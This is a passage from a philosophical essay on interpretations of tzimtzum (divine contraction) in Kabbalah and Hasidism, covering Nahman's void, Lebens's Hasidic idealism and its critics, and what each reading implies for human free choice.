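Nahman's followers have generally explained the void as concealment. Nahman of Cheryn, a later member of the school, wrote that God is so well hidden there that people compare it to an empty void. On this reading, God never left, and the void is a test of whether a person will go on believing when God cannot be found. This reading agrees with what Nahman calls the actual truth, but it weakens the first half of his argument, because a place that only resembles an empty one would still be full of God.

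Magid rejects this reading. He thinks Nahman had little interest in what the void is and cared mainly about what it is like to feel that God is absent. Other Hasidic masters called this absence an illusion to be overcome in communion with God, but Magid thinks Nahman would not dismiss it so easily. Magid's account fits most of the lesson, which deals with doubt. It fits the opening less well, because Nahman argues there about how a world could exist, before there was anyone to feel God's absence.

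Eliezer Schweid, a historian of Jewish thought, read Nahman's stories more bleakly, as describing a world completely cut off from God. Magid replies that Nahman claims to resolve the crisis, which is true of this lesson, where the tzaddik's melody raises the fallen souls.

The scholar Joseph Weiss gave the contradiction the most weight. Meir's *Tiqqun ha-Paradox* quotes a 1940s letter in which Weiss says that God too is inside the contradiction, and calls this Nahman's great innovation. Weiss thought this idea gave people the strength to remain in the contradiction, since they know they are not alone there. In a 1945 report he wrote that for Nahman the contradiction belongs to reality as a whole and not only to human thought. Weiss said that reading the Protestant theologian Emil Brunner, who described human beings as living in contradiction, had helped him understand Nahman.

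Lesson 64 does not support Weiss very well. Nahman says that the questions from the void have an answer and that people will one day understand the void, so the contradiction seems to come from the limits of our understanding. Weiss may have had better evidence in other lessons.

Zvi Mark argues against both Weiss and Arthur Green, whose biography *Tormented Master* portrays Nahman as in conflict with his own faith. According to The Jerusalem Post's review of Mark's *Mysticism and Madness*, he thinks Weiss and Green overlooked the mystical meaning of key passages. For Mark, silence and not knowing are ways of giving up the self and cleaving to God. The end of lesson 64 partly supports this view, because the tzaddik's silence leads to the highest kind of faith. But Nahman tells ordinary people to stay out of the void, so they get no such benefit from it.

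### What the contradiction explains

Accepting the contradiction does not explain how a finite world can exist. Nahman says that God must be both absent and present, and leaves the explanation to the future. Ricchi had also admitted that he did not know how God could withdraw, but he had only one mysterious claim to defend.

In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who took it as plainly true that the void is both empty and full could prove anything about it. Nahman's ban on reasoning about these questions would prevent this, but he cannot consistently rule out reasoning altogether, because he used it himself to show that the void must be both.

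Nahman does say more than the other readers about why some doubts persist. Ricchi thought the residue was so bright that creatures could not notice God's absence, which makes it hard to see why anyone would feel it. Chabad explains why people do not see God, but expects contemplation to help. Nahman explains why thinking harder can make some doubts worse, and advises people when this happens. Shagar, an Israeli rabbi whom Sefaria quotes, applied the advice to people who cannot prove that their values are true. He says that at some point he will stop asking, because "the answer no longer concerns me".

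However, none of this requires a contradiction. If God were present but hidden too deeply for reason to find, the same unanswerable questions would arise, and faith and silence would be just as appropriate. Nahman of Cheryn's reading therefore keeps nearly everything in the lesson that is useful to a person in doubt.

The contradiction is unavoidable only for someone who accepts all of Nahman's premises. Anyone else can treat it as a reason to reject one. The most doubtful premise is that a world cannot exist in a place that Ein Sof fills. Nahman takes this from Luria's story without arguing for it, unless he meant his comparison with the scholars as an argument.

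## Can separateness be only an appearance?

Figurative readers avoid Nahman's contradiction, and the strongest of them say that creatures only seem to be separate from God. Michael Abraham thinks this makes no sense, because he cannot see to whom they would seem separate.

### To whom does it seem?

In his lecture *God and the World*, Abraham calls the figurative reading empty rather than false. (The English is a machine translation of an automatic transcript, so his exact wording may be unreliable.) He starts from Descartes's argument that anyone who thinks must exist, since a person must exist even to doubt his own existence. If nothing exists besides God, there are no such people for God to hide from.

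Abraham thinks calling the contraction a metaphor doesn't help. A metaphor has to stand for something and explain it to somebody, so he asks whether God is telling parables to himself.

A listener objects that God did create a world but didn't withdraw from it. Abraham replies that he is asking what the world is, not where God is. If God and the world are two things, he says, the listener has accepted a literal contraction, and if they are one, God created nothing. The listener suggests that there only seems to be a world. Abraham answers that on this view he doesn't exist either, so it can't seem that way to him.

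The objection is that if creatures are not real, there is nobody to be deceived, and if they are real, something other than God exists. In *The Holy One, Blessed be He, and the World*, a 2025 answer to a question on his website, Abraham again calls the figurative thesis nonsense and dismisses Schneerson's distinction between the light and its source as "just empty words".

The first half of the dilemma seems right, and it is a serious problem for acosmism. An illusion is an experience, so somebody has to have it. God can't be the one deceived, because according to the *Tanya* the concealment hides nothing from him.

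The second half is weaker because Abraham uses "literal contraction" to mean that something other than God exists, whereas Ricchi meant that God's essence is absent from the void. A person can believe, as Fraenkel does, both that the world is other than God and that God is fully present in it.

Abraham even supplies an argument for this position. In the same lecture he criticises the philosopher Leibniz, who held that two things with exactly the same properties are one thing. Abraham imagines two drops of water that are alike in every way, including their location. He says this may be physically impossible, but it is logically possible. If two drops could share a place and still be two things, so could God and a stone, and God would not have to leave that place for the stone to be something other than God.

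Descartes's argument also proves less than Abraham needs, because it shows that a thinker exists but not that the thinker exists independently. A child who believes the moon makes its own light is right that there is moonlight but wrong about where it comes from. A creature could likewise be right that it exists but wrong that it exists apart from God. But a figurative reader who says this still has to explain what it means to be real without being separate.

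### Real but not fundamental

In *Nothing Else*, Lebens collects passages in which writers from Cordovero in the sixteenth century to Shneur Zalman say that nothing exists besides God. He argues that they did not mean that God is the only thing there is.

One of his reasons comes from Bertrand Russell's argument against philosophers who believed that only one thing exists. These philosophers have to turn every statement about two things into a statement about the whole. "Two is greater than one" becomes something like "the whole made up of one and two contains a difference in size". But "one is greater than two" becomes the same statement, so they can't tell the true statement from the false one.

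Those who hold that all is one usually reply that ordinary statements are only partly true. But then their own doctrine is also only partly true, because saying that all is one already distinguishes a subject from what is said about it. Any conclusion they draw from the doctrine might depend on the part that is false. Dessler faced a similar difficulty when he said that creatures have only relative truth.

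Lebens also points out that the Kabbalists usually qualify their claims. They say that creatures are nothing in relation to God, or have no existence except through him. He takes this to mean that God is the only *fundamental* thing. Other things exist, but they exist because of God.

Lebens adapts this idea from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who thinks the universe as a whole is more basic than any of its parts. A Kabbalist could apply Schaffer's view directly by making God the whole, with the world as his body. Lebens rejects this because God would then have physical parts, while Jewish tradition generally holds that God has no body and that Ein Sof has no parts.

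So Lebens can tell Abraham that God and the world are two things, and that the world depends on God. But nearly every believer accepts that dependence, including Ricchi, who put God outside the world. Lebens needs a closer kind of dependence to show that the world never left God.

### From omnipotence to idealism

Tyron Goldschmidt and Lebens (2020), in *Divine contractions*, an article in the journal *Religious Studies*, argue that the world depends on God as an idea depends on a mind. Their view is a form of idealism, and it helps to distinguish three versions:

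- *Berkeleyan idealism*, after the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, holds that everything is either a mind or an idea in a mind. There can be many minds.
- *Hasidic idealism*, as *Nothing Else* describes it, holds that everything other than God's mind is an idea in God's mind. This leaves open whether some of God's ideas are also minds.
- *Extreme Hasidic idealism*, which Lebens defends in his book *The Principles of Judaism*, adds that no mind exists except God's. As Franks (2022), in *Analytic Hasidism*, sums it up, "we exist only in God's imagination".

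Goldschmidt and Lebens think that contraction solves a logical problem, not a spatial one. Lebens observes that the series of whole numbers is infinite, and that it stays infinite even though tables and chairs exist. Likewise, an infinite God need not crowd anything out. They therefore take the light that filled everything in Vital's account as a metaphor for one of God's perfections. On their reading, the missing room is logical room, because that perfection would make a world outside God impossible.

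Omnipotence is one of the perfections they propose. The argument, which *Nothing Else* gives in a short form, runs as follows:

1. God is omnipotent, so whatever he wills comes about.
2. Every feature of every created object therefore depends wholly on God's willing it.
3. If every feature of an object depends wholly on a mind's willing it, the object is an idea in that mind.
4. Every created object is therefore an idea in God's mind.

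If the argument works, an omnipotent God can't make anything outside his own mind. He could give up some of his power to make this possible, which would be a real contraction. Or he could make a world that stays in his mind and only appears to be outside it. Lebens thinks the Hasidic writers chose the second option, since they believed God never gives up a perfection.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A teacher can be able to silence her class whenever she likes without being the source of every whisper. Lebens says in the same article that things sometimes go differently from how God wills, because God has given creatures free will and restrains himself. If so, some of what is true of people does not depend wholly on God's willing it. Whether a character in God's mind could choose anything is a separate problem. Shneur Zalman's belief that God renews each thing at every moment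 would support the second step better than omnipotence does, but only for readers who accept that belief.

Lebens considers a different objection to this step. If someone is human by nature, even God can't will that person to be a fish, so what the person is like depends partly on his nature. Lebens answers that God chose to make a human in the first place, and that at that moment everything about the person depended on God. The person was therefore an idea, and ideas do not later become something else.

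The argument depends mostly on its third step. Zimmerman (2022), in *On the Argument from Omnipotence to Idealism*, challenges that step with a story about two angels. God gives one angel the power to will that there be matter in the middle of a room, and gives the other the power to will that any matter there have certain properties. Together they produce a particle, and everything about it depends on what they will. But neither has a complete idea of the particle, so it isn't an idea in either angel's mind. Then one angel stops and the other does both jobs. Zimmerman sees no reason why the next particle should be a mere idea when the first was not, since it comes about in the same way.

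Lebens (2022), in *Responses to Three Critiques*, accepts that the third step needs more detail. The object must depend on just one mind, directly and at all times, for its existence and all its properties, and no other mind may have a veto. Everything God creates would pass this test, but the angels' particles fail it because either two minds make them or one angel fills in only for a while.

The new conditions exclude Zimmerman's cases, but they don't remove the doubt those cases raise. Having complete control over a thing seems different from thinking of it, and it isn't clear why more complete or longer-lasting control should turn into thought. Lebens's remaining support is that he finds it hard to see how anything except an idea could come from nothing. Many theists believe that God made things other than ideas from nothing, so they have little reason to accept this premise.

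A weaker idealism is easier to defend. Vallicella, in *Is Classical Theism a Type of Idealism?*, argues without appealing to tzimtzum that if God created everything else, nothing uncreated exists independently of every mind, including God's. A theist can accept this and still deny that a stone is a thought.

### The author and the character

Abraham complained that the figurative reading has no meaning. To answer him, Lebens needs only to show that the world could be a set of ideas in God's mind, even if his proof that it must be one fails.

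He uses the example of Sherlock Holmes. In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories Holmes is a real man, but outside them he is only an idea of Doyle's. If Holmes's friend Dr Watson searched every house in the London of the stories, he would find neither Doyle nor a gap where Doyle used to be. Yet every brick in that city is there because Doyle thought of it, and he didn't have to withdraw from anywhere to make room for it.

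An imagined world takes up no room beside the person who imagines it, so Emden's question about where a world could fit doesn't arise.

An author can also write himself into his story. Lebens suggests that God is a character in his own story, in which he creates a world outside himself and contracts to make room for it. The literal reading is then true within the story, and the figurative reading is true outside it, where God never contracts but "just imagines that he does". This is a little like Schneerson's later view, which allowed the literal reading to be true of a lower world.

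The model also explains Hayyim of Volozhin's two sides better than ordinary differences in point of view do. It can be true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that a detective lives in Baker Street, even though no such man ever lived. Similarly, a filthy alley could exist in God's story while only God and his ideas exist outside it. Hayyim placed God's names and attributes on our side. Lebens makes a similar claim in a discussion on the website of the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism, APJ (2022), where he writes that God speaks to people only as a character in the story and not "from His transcendence".

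If people are characters, it is no surprise that they can't find God by looking around. In *Revelation through Concealment*, Lebens draws on Kabbalah to answer the philosopher John Schellenberg, who argues that if God existed, it would be easy to believe in him.

The model fits one of the two old sayings about God and place much better than the other. It implies that the world is in God's mind but God is not in the world, which is very nearly what the rabbis meant by calling him the place of the world. The saying about the thornbush is harder to fit, because the author is not in the thornbush. Lebens suggests, much as Ricchi did, that God's omnipresence could mean that his power and knowledge reach everywhere. Shneur Zalman wanted more than that, but Lebens could reply that a thornbush made of God's thinking is closer to God than anything could be by sharing a place with him.

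### Is anyone deceived?

Lebens can answer several of Abraham's questions. Abraham asked whether God was telling parables to himself, and Lebens more or less says yes, since it is "as if he's telling himself a story". A storyteller doesn't need an audience. Lebens also holds that ideas exist and are distinct from the mind that has them, so he considers the world real and denies that his view is acosmism. On Abraham's definition he would even count as a literalist.

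It is harder to say who is deceived. In one story, Holmes lets Watson believe for three years that he is dead. It is true in the story that Watson is deceived and grieves, but no actual person is deceived or grieving. If people are to God as Watson is to Doyle, then it is true in God's story that they feel separate from God, but nobody actually feels it. Descartes's argument seems to rule this out, because a person with toothache knows that something actually hurts, not just that something hurts in a story.

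This is a very serious problem for the extreme version. If God's mind is the only one, our experiences must be either God's or nobody's. If they are God's, then God feels separate from himself, and the concealment hides something from him.

The more moderate version can say that some of God's ideas are also minds. Perhaps when God imagines a person completely, somebody has that person's experiences. That person would exist, and so could be mistaken about being independent of God. But no novelist has ever created a mind by imagining a character, so the comparison with Holmes can't explain how this happens. A mind that feels its own pain also seems much more separate from God than Holmes is from Doyle.

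The model therefore replaces Abraham's objection with a different question without fully answering it. Abraham asked how a creature that doesn't exist could be deceived, and there is no possible answer to that. Lebens instead has to explain how a thought could itself be a thinker. Such an explanation might exist, so those who read tzimtzum figuratively are better off than before.

In *Hassidic Idealism and the Meaning of Life*, Lebens argues that if his view is true, every moment of a person's life has cosmic significance, contrary to the worry that a life in God's imagination would be worth less than an ordinary one. This significance, too, would matter much more to people who really have experiences than to characters like Watson.

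### Could God have imagined something else?

Mullins (2022), in *Creation and Idealism in Analytic Jewish Philosophy*, sets out another of Lebens's arguments, which Lebens also developed with Goldschmidt. A perfectly rational God does nothing pointless. If Hasidic idealism is even possible, God could make a world that appears exactly like ours without making any matter outside his mind. Such matter would then be pointless, so God didn't make any. If the argument works, anyone who admits that Hasidic idealism might be true has to accept that it is true.

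Mullins thinks physical things have value in themselves, which would give God a reason to make them. Lebens replies that, according to Jewish tradition, God created the world for the sake of creatures' moral lives and experiences, and these would be the same without matter.

But a world that *appears* like ours has to appear to somebody. Lebens first stated his argument for Berkeleyan idealism, which has plenty of minds for the world to appear to. He says the argument also works for the extreme version, though Mullins finds it "a bit hazy" how the restated argument should go. Abraham's question applies here too. If God's mind is the only one, there are no creatures whose experiences would be the same with or without matter, so the argument is more convincing for a version that keeps creatures' minds.

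In his main objections, Mullins tries to show that extreme Hasidic idealism is impossible. Theists commonly hold that God has always had ideas of every world he could create, because he knows his own nature perfectly. If a world is only God's ideas, then God was never without a world and did not create one from nothing. Every possible world would also be as real as this one, since God has ideas of them all, and he would have had no choice about any of them. Mullins (2023) develops the objection about God's freedom further in *Theism Does Not Give Birth to Idealism*.

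Lebens answers that having an idea is different from selecting it. He borrows this from the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who holds that a novelist creates something new by picking out an idea, even though the idea already existed. Likewise, God creates our world by picking out one set of his ideas. Lebens adds that in Genesis God speaks the world into being rather than merely thinking it, and he develops the point in *Creation and Modality*. If the distinction fails, he would say that God is free within the story even if he is not free outside it, though he guesses that this won't satisfy Mullins.

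The distinction gives God a choice but makes other parts of the view harder to defend. Lebens speaks of a moment before creation when God selects his ideas. That sounds like a change in God, and *Nothing Else* says that God never changes. Lebens could say that God selects eternally, but then it is harder to say that God was once alone and later created a world.

God must also have complete ideas of people he did not select. If being imagined completely is enough to give someone experiences, these people also have experiences and feel as real to themselves as anyone does. If it isn't enough, selecting an idea must somehow turn it into a person who can feel, which a novelist doesn't do by choosing one plot over another.

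## Free choice under each reading

Suppose God did create people who really think and feel, with or without withdrawing to do it. They might still have no say in what they do. Take Reuben, a shop assistant who is alone with an open till and is deciding whether to steal from it. If the decision is to be his own, God may have to hold something back, and there are at least four things that a withdrawal might remove:

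- *Presence*: God's own being is not in the shop.
- *Sustaining*: God does not keep Reuben, his hand and the money in existence from moment to moment.
- *Knowledge*: God does not know beforehand what Reuben will choose.
- *Power to intervene*: God cannot, or will not, settle the matter himself by stopping Reuben's hand or changing what he wants.

God could withdraw from the world and still sustain it, know what people plan to do and intervene in their lives. It is easy to assume otherwise, because a God who has withdrawn sounds like one who leaves people alone.

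### Bread of shame

In *Da'at Tevunot*, a dialogue between the soul and the intellect, Luzzatto argues that God wanted people to choose because he wanted to give his creatures complete good. Earned good is more complete than a handout, he reasons, so God wanted them to receive it "through merit and not as charity" (as translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Purpose of Creation in the Thought of the Ramchal*). To earn it, they needed a choice, with reward and punishment attached. In his "138 Openings" he adds that God wanted the good to be so perfect that its recipients would not even feel ashamed.

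Kabbalists call an unearned good "bread of shame". *Blessings, Baggage, and Bacon?* (2026), a study sheet, traces the idea to several places in the *Zohar*, and the metaphor to a remark in the Jerusalem Talmud that someone who eats his neighbour's food is ashamed to look at him. The first well-known use of the phrase is by Joseph Karo, a contemporary of Luria's in Safed.

If God made Reuben honest in the way he makes water wet, Reuben's honesty would be another gift from God, and so would any reward for it. Luzzatto's argument therefore depends on Reuben's restraint coming from Reuben himself, but not on where God is.

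Abraham raises the objection that God designed human feelings, so he could have made people who take free gifts without embarrassment. If shame is only a feeling, I don't think Luzzatto has an answer.

Luzzatto has a better argument in *Derekh Hashem* ("The Way of God"). Feldman (2013) paraphrases section 1:3:1 as saying that people have to reach perfection by their own volition. Feldman explains that by choosing well, they acquire something of God's own perfection and become free agents as he is, although God's freedom is inherent and he had to implant ours. On this argument, an unearned good would lack something however its recipient felt about it, just as a medal for a race someone did not run does not make him a runner, even if he wears it proudly.

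Luzzatto thought the final purpose of the world was the revelation of God's unity, not free choice. In *Da'at Tevunot*, the soul asks why the argument from merit is not enough. The intellect replies that the prophets promise a redemption that does not depend on merit, and say that God will remove the inclination to evil and compel people to serve him. If reward for free choices were the whole point, the arrangement would go on forever. For now, God lets evil act as though it were independent, but in the end everyone will see that it served him. Yeshivat Har Etzion gives the example of Haman in the book of Esther, whose every move against the Jews helped bring about his own ruin.

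This is compatible with the argument from merit if people earn something now and keep it afterwards. It is harder to reconcile with the argument in *Derekh Hashem*, because people would lose the freedom that had made them like God. Haman's story also does not show that God made his decisions for him. God could put Reuben's theft to good use, but Reuben would still have stolen the money.

### Reuben at the till

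On Ricchi's literal reading, God's essence is outside the world, and so not in the shop. But God still knows what Reuben is doing, as the king at the window knows about the filth, and can have him stopped. God also keeps him in existence from outside. The withdrawal keeps God's essence out of the hand that takes the money, which mattered to Ricchi because of God's honour, but it adds little to Reuben's freedom to choose.

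For Shneur Zalman, God remains fully present in the shop. His creative speech is inside the coins and Reuben's hand, and holds them in existence even during the theft. The contraction hides this from Reuben. If he could see the power that creates him, he would not see a separate self that might gain by stealing. Concealment therefore makes temptation possible, though it doesn't follow that God leaves the outcome to Reuben.

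Hayyim of Volozhin would say that from our side the money belongs to the shopkeeper and the law forbids Reuben to touch it, while from God's side there is no distinction between Reuben, the shopkeeper and the till. Reuben would repeat the mistake of the student in the filthy alley if he concluded that nobody owns the money and nobody can steal it. Hayyim can keep choice on our side, along with the law. Whether anyone chooses from God's side depends on how strictly he meant his remark that there is no creature there.

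The remaining reading is that God limited his will. In Luzzatto and in the notes attributed to the Gaon, this limit explains why the world is finite. It doesn't by itself give Reuben a choice, because God could still will every detail of a finite world. Meir Simcha of Dvinsk (1843–1926), a rabbi in what is now Latvia, extended the limit to human choice in *Meshekh Hokhmah*, his commentary on the Torah. He identifies the image of God in Genesis with free will. In the translation in Sefaria's *Free Will and Foreknowledge*, he calls free will "a constriction of Godliness", because God makes room for his creatures to do as they choose and removes the decree from their particular acts. He takes "Let us make man in our image" to mean "let us leave a place for man's choice".

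Luzzatto's argument from merit needs the kind of contraction that Meir Simcha describes, although Meir Simcha is explaining a verse in Genesis rather than Luria's void. In this contraction, God could decide whether Reuben steals but declines to. Luzzatto says in the "138 Openings" that no other will exists except through God's. This need not conflict with Meir Simcha's view, since an ambassador may decide whether to sign a treaty even though his authority to sign it exists only through the government that sent him.

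| Reading | Presence | Sustaining | Knowledge of the choice | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (Ricchi) | Removed | Stays, from outside | Stays | Stays |
| Chabad | Stays, but hidden | Stays, inside each thing | Stays | Stays |
| Two-sided (Hayyim) | Stays on God's side, hidden on ours | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Contraction of will (Meir Simcha) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, but God does not decide the act |

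### Why absence is not enough

The literal reading removes the most obvious obstacle to free choice, the presence of God's essence, but Reuben could be entirely alone and still not be free. His debts, habits and appetite could still determine what he does. An essay on freedom at Kabbalah.info compares a person to a stew on a stove, which has no choice but to cook, because Providence has harnessed living creatures with the two chains of pleasure and pain. Those chains could bind Reuben even where God's essence is absent. Distance from God's essence is also not enough to make something free, since a stone in the vacated space is as far from it as Reuben is and chooses nothing.

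Abraham distinguishes three ways in which an act might come about. Earlier causes may determine it, it may happen at random, or a person may do it for a purpose without anything causing him to. Only the last is a choice, since a theft that happened at random would be no more Reuben's own act than one he could not help. God's absence would remove at most one possible cause of the theft, so it would not show whether the theft was determined, random or chosen.

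### Does presence take choice away?

If God were in the shop, unseen, and did nothing, Reuben would decide just as he would in front of a camera he had not noticed, though he might decide differently if he noticed.

According to the Talmud, God held a mountain over the Israelites at Sinai until they accepted the Torah. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Free Will in the Thought of R. Meir Simcha* explains that Meir Simcha read this figuratively, as a direct experience of God so overpowering that it briefly took away their choice. The people then asked Moses to bring them the rest of the commandments because they wanted to be able to choose again. Meir Simcha thought angels were permanently in the Israelites' condition at Sinai, because they understand God's greatness so well that they can only obey.

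The Talmud adds that people who accepted the Torah under compulsion had an excuse for breaking it. Meir Simcha therefore held that before the Jews reaffirmed the covenant in the time of Esther, God punished them only for crimes forbidden to everyone, such as murder and idolatry.

God's *evident* presence took away choice at Sinai, so Shneur Zalman and Hayyim can hold that God is present wherever people choose, as long as he stays hidden. But even evident presence may not remove choice. A man offered water or poison will pick the water, though nobody has forced him. Perhaps the Israelites at Sinai could still choose and had only lost the temptation to refuse. Luzzatto's argument would still give God a reason to hide, because people earn little credit for a choice when nothing tempts them to choose otherwise.

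God's sustaining of each thing threatens choice more than his presence does. If God makes Reuben anew at every moment, with Reuben's hand a little closer to the money each time, God seems to be moving the hand. Goldschmidt and Lebens discuss a similar case, in which God sustains every moment of an artist's work on a canvas. They suggest that God may will the colours on it "in virtue of willingly respecting the freedom of the artist". This seems right, but it requires God to leave the next brushstroke to the artist. Continuous creation is compatible with choice if God also contracts his will in Meir Simcha's sense, and I cannot see how the two could be compatible without that contraction.

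### The knowledge God gave up

God still knows what Reuben will do under every reading in the table. The Mishnah says that everything is foreseen and that freedom is given. But if God knew yesterday that Reuben would steal, and God cannot be wrong, it is hard to see how Reuben can leave the money alone today.

Maimonides answered that God's knowledge is God himself, so nobody can understand how he knows things, though we can be sure that people's acts are in their own power. His critic Abraham ben David, known as the Raavad, complained that a scholar should not start what he does not know how to finish. Meir Simcha defended Maimonides by arguing that we can prove something exists without understanding it. The fourteenth-century philosopher Gersonides held that God knows people's acts only in a general way.

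Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* offers another solution, comparing God to someone at a summit who sees a whole mountain road at once, while travellers on the road cannot see past the next bend. If God is above time in this way, he sees Reuben steal without making him do it.

Michael Abraham rejects this. In *The Question of Foreknowledge and Free Will 3*, he argues that if information about the theft already exists, Reuben cannot do otherwise, even if nobody looks at it. He therefore thinks that God doesn't know whether Reuben will steal. He finds support in the *Or ha-Hayyim*, Hayyim ibn Attar's eighteenth-century Torah commentary, which says that God withheld this knowledge from himself so that people could choose. Taken literally, this would be like God covering his eyes, and Reuben still would not be free because the information would still exist. Abraham prefers a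 more charitable reading, that God kept the information from existing by giving people a choice. In *Free Choice*, he compares knowing such a thing in advance to making a square circle, and holds that God's inability to do either is not a weakness.

Isaiah Horowitz, a Kabbalist born in the 1560s and known as the Shelah after his main book, had said something similar. He borrowed a distinction from the law of inheritance, under which a firstborn son takes a double share of what his father possessed, but not of property still due to the father. According to Horowitz, God knows what is due to happen as things stand, but it is not established until somebody chooses. God might know about Reuben's debts and expect him to steal, but Reuben could still choose not to. Horowitz also used this distinction to explain why God says to Abraham, after the binding of Isaac, "Now I know that you are a God-fearing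 man". God had already known Abraham's fear of God as something due, and Abraham's choice established it.

Horowitz and Shneur Zalman draw nearly opposite conclusions from Maimonides's formula that God knows things by knowing himself. Shneur Zalman infers that God must be present in whatever he knows. Horowitz infers that if a choice really belongs to Reuben, God will not know it by knowing himself until the act has left its mark above. Horowitz's inference seems better to me, at least if one already believes that the choice is not in God's hands.

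But if God finds out what Reuben does, God changes. Meir Simcha rejected any limit on foreknowledge partly for this reason. Ergas raised the same objection to a literal withdrawal, and it is no weaker when God gives up knowledge. Abraham seems willing to accept the consequence. He says in *Contraction* that God is not complete and needs people to complete him, but Luzzatto insisted that God has no need of his creatures.

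Abraham is less consistent about whether any of this is tzimtzum. In *Tzimtzum Literally Understood*, a reader suggests to him that human power to do evil is a greater contraction than the creation of matter, because it impairs God's power. Abraham agrees that this contraction exists and sees no difficulty in it, since God "constricted Himself of His own will". The reader apparently raised the point again a few weeks later, and Abraham asked why a person's choosing should count as a contraction of God at all, unless the reason is that God does not know the result. He may mean only that this kind of contraction has nothing to do with space.

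God's giving up knowledge would not make Reuben free. On Abraham's account, the information is missing *because* Reuben has a choice, so God's ignorance results from Reuben's freedom and cannot be its source. God would be equally ignorant of a truly random event, which involves no choice.

### A choice with no cause

If Reuben's decision is neither caused nor random, it still needs a source, and Chabad looks for that source in God's essence. Shneur Zalman wrote in the twentieth letter collected in the *Tanya* that only God's essence exists of itself, with no prior cause, and that it alone can therefore make something out of nothing. Later Chabad teaching treats a free choice as this kind of uncaused beginning.

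According to this teaching, people do not choose freely when they follow reason or desire. Someone who sees clearly that an action is right cannot help preferring it, just as a father cannot help wanting his son to do well. In both cases, the thing chosen determines the choice. Reuben is therefore compelled whether he takes the money out of greed or leaves it because he understands that theft is wrong.

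A choice is free when nothing draws a person towards it and he still makes it himself. Someone who casts lots is open to either result, but he has not made the choice himself. Chabad holds that only the essence of the soul can choose freely in this sense, and that the soul is literally a part of God. Even indifference would be a kind of constraint on God, so God's essence must be free of indifference as well.

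On this account, a creature is free because God's essence has not withdrawn, although people often suppose that God had to withdraw so that creatures could be free. If Ricchi were right that the essence withdrew, the space it left would contain nothing from which a free choice could come.

I find the account of reasons hard to accept. If Reuben left the money because he thought of the shopkeeper's loss, we would praise him for it. If that thought played no part in his decision, his honesty is hard to distinguish from luck. Chabad might reply that reasons inform him without compelling him. That is plausible, but then a person could choose freely for a reason, and the contrast between free choice and reason or desire would be too sharp.

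Another question is who makes the choice. If the part of Reuben that decides is literally a part of God, God may have made the decision. Chabad wants the essence of the soul to be both Reuben's innermost self and something divine.

### Izbica: choice as an appearance

Mordechai Yosef Leiner (1801–1854), a Hasidic master in the Polish town of Izbica, drew the contrary conclusion. The Talmud says that everything is in the hands of heaven except the fear of heaven, which leaves at least a person's piety up to him. Boshnack notes in *Man vs. Prophecy?* that Leiner repeatedly reversed this, saying "including the fear of heaven".

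My Jewish Learning's *The Denial of Free Will in Hasidic Thought* connects such views with the figurative reading of tzimtzum. If the contraction produced only an appearance of separateness, Reuben's sense that he acts on his own is part of that appearance. Leiner called it haughtiness for a person to think he has power or existence of his own.

His disciple Tzadok ha-Kohen, who accused Ricchi of making God a body, put it more plainly. "Free choice is only from the perspective of this world", he wrote, and anyone who cleaves to God entirely will realize that there is no such freedom. He still held that people are free in their attitude to what they do. To repent is to recognize that God did everything, and this recognition turns sins into merits. Tzadok illustrates this with a parable he attributes to the Baal Shem Tov. A man disguises himself as a sea captain to test his wife, and when she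 refuses him, he forces her to have sex with him. She comes to her husband heartbroken, and he tells her that he was the captain, so she has never been with anyone else. Tzadok says God will likewise show Israel that its sins came from him.

The parable does not fit Reuben. The wife resisted and has nothing to repent of, whereas Reuben wants the money.

Leiner's position is also in dispute. Boshnack reports that Leiner's grandson, Gershon Henoch of Radzyn, wrote an essay to show that Leiner believed in free choice. Leiner's son Shmuel Dov Asher was more interested in how people respond to what God has fixed. He connected the story of Moses's spies with a prophecy that Moses would die and Joshua would lead Israel into the land. The spies slandered the land to keep Moses alive. They failed and suffered for it, but Joshua accepted the prophecy. On this view, people can choose how to respond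 even when they cannot change the outcome. The view is attractive, but it is not an obvious reading of "including the fear of heaven".

The argument from tzimtzum against free will is weaker than it looks. My Jewish Learning concedes that tzimtzum makes free will no more illusory than tables and chairs. If the till is real enough for Reuben to steal from, his choice should be real enough to make him a thief. Anyone who accepts that the till is real but denies the choice needs a further argument.

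Tzadok has the opposite difficulty with attitudes. If God does Reuben's deeds because nothing exists apart from God, the same reasoning should apply to Reuben's repentance, and to his honesty if he left the money alone. Any reward would then be bread of shame again. Abraham objects that treating God as the one who performs human acts removes the human being.

Luzzatto had also said that evil would turn out to have served God, but he thought people would discover this only at the end of history. Tzadok says a penitent can discover it now. That belief may comfort Reuben after he has stolen and regretted it, but it would be dangerous while he was deciding whether to steal, because it could excuse the theft. Hayyim addresses this danger with his rule that people must live according to "our side", the human point of view.

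### Can a character choose?

Lebens took part of his idealism from Leiner. In *God and his imaginary friends* (2014), he works from Herzl Hefter's interpretation of Leiner and asks what follows if the world is God's dream or story. Tikkun's *Characters in a Divine Story* quotes Leiner's remark that everything in this world is "but a dream in need of interpretation". Lebens takes him to mean that God is the author, but that the characters still somehow decide what the story is about.

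Shatz (2022), in *Samuel Lebens, The Principles of Judaism*, explains that Lebens thinks people have free will inside God's story and do not exist outside it. A story can have free characters. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov could have turned back on the stairs, and a reader who thought him a puppet would have misunderstood the novel. But Dostoevsky decided that he would go up, and nothing Raskolnikov decided changed what Dostoevsky wrote.

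Currie (2026), in *Is God's Creation a Fictional World?*, argues that authors invite readers to imagine that certain people exist, but do not create those people. He also denies that being true in a story is a way of being true. He thinks it is more like being true according to somebody, who may be wrong. If a novelist wrote that Currie had discovered important philosophical truths, that would not give Currie a chance to discover them. On this view, a story in which Reuben chooses does not give anybody a choice. Lebens could say that God can do more than novelists can, but Currie replies that we would then need to know what this extra power is, and the comparison with novelists would no longer explain creation.

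The more moderate idealism, on which some of God's ideas are minds, gives Reuben a better chance of choosing freely. God might imagine him completely up to the moment of decision and leave the next moment open. God would then be less like a novelist and more like the game master of a role-playing game, who describes the shop and waits for the player to say what he does.

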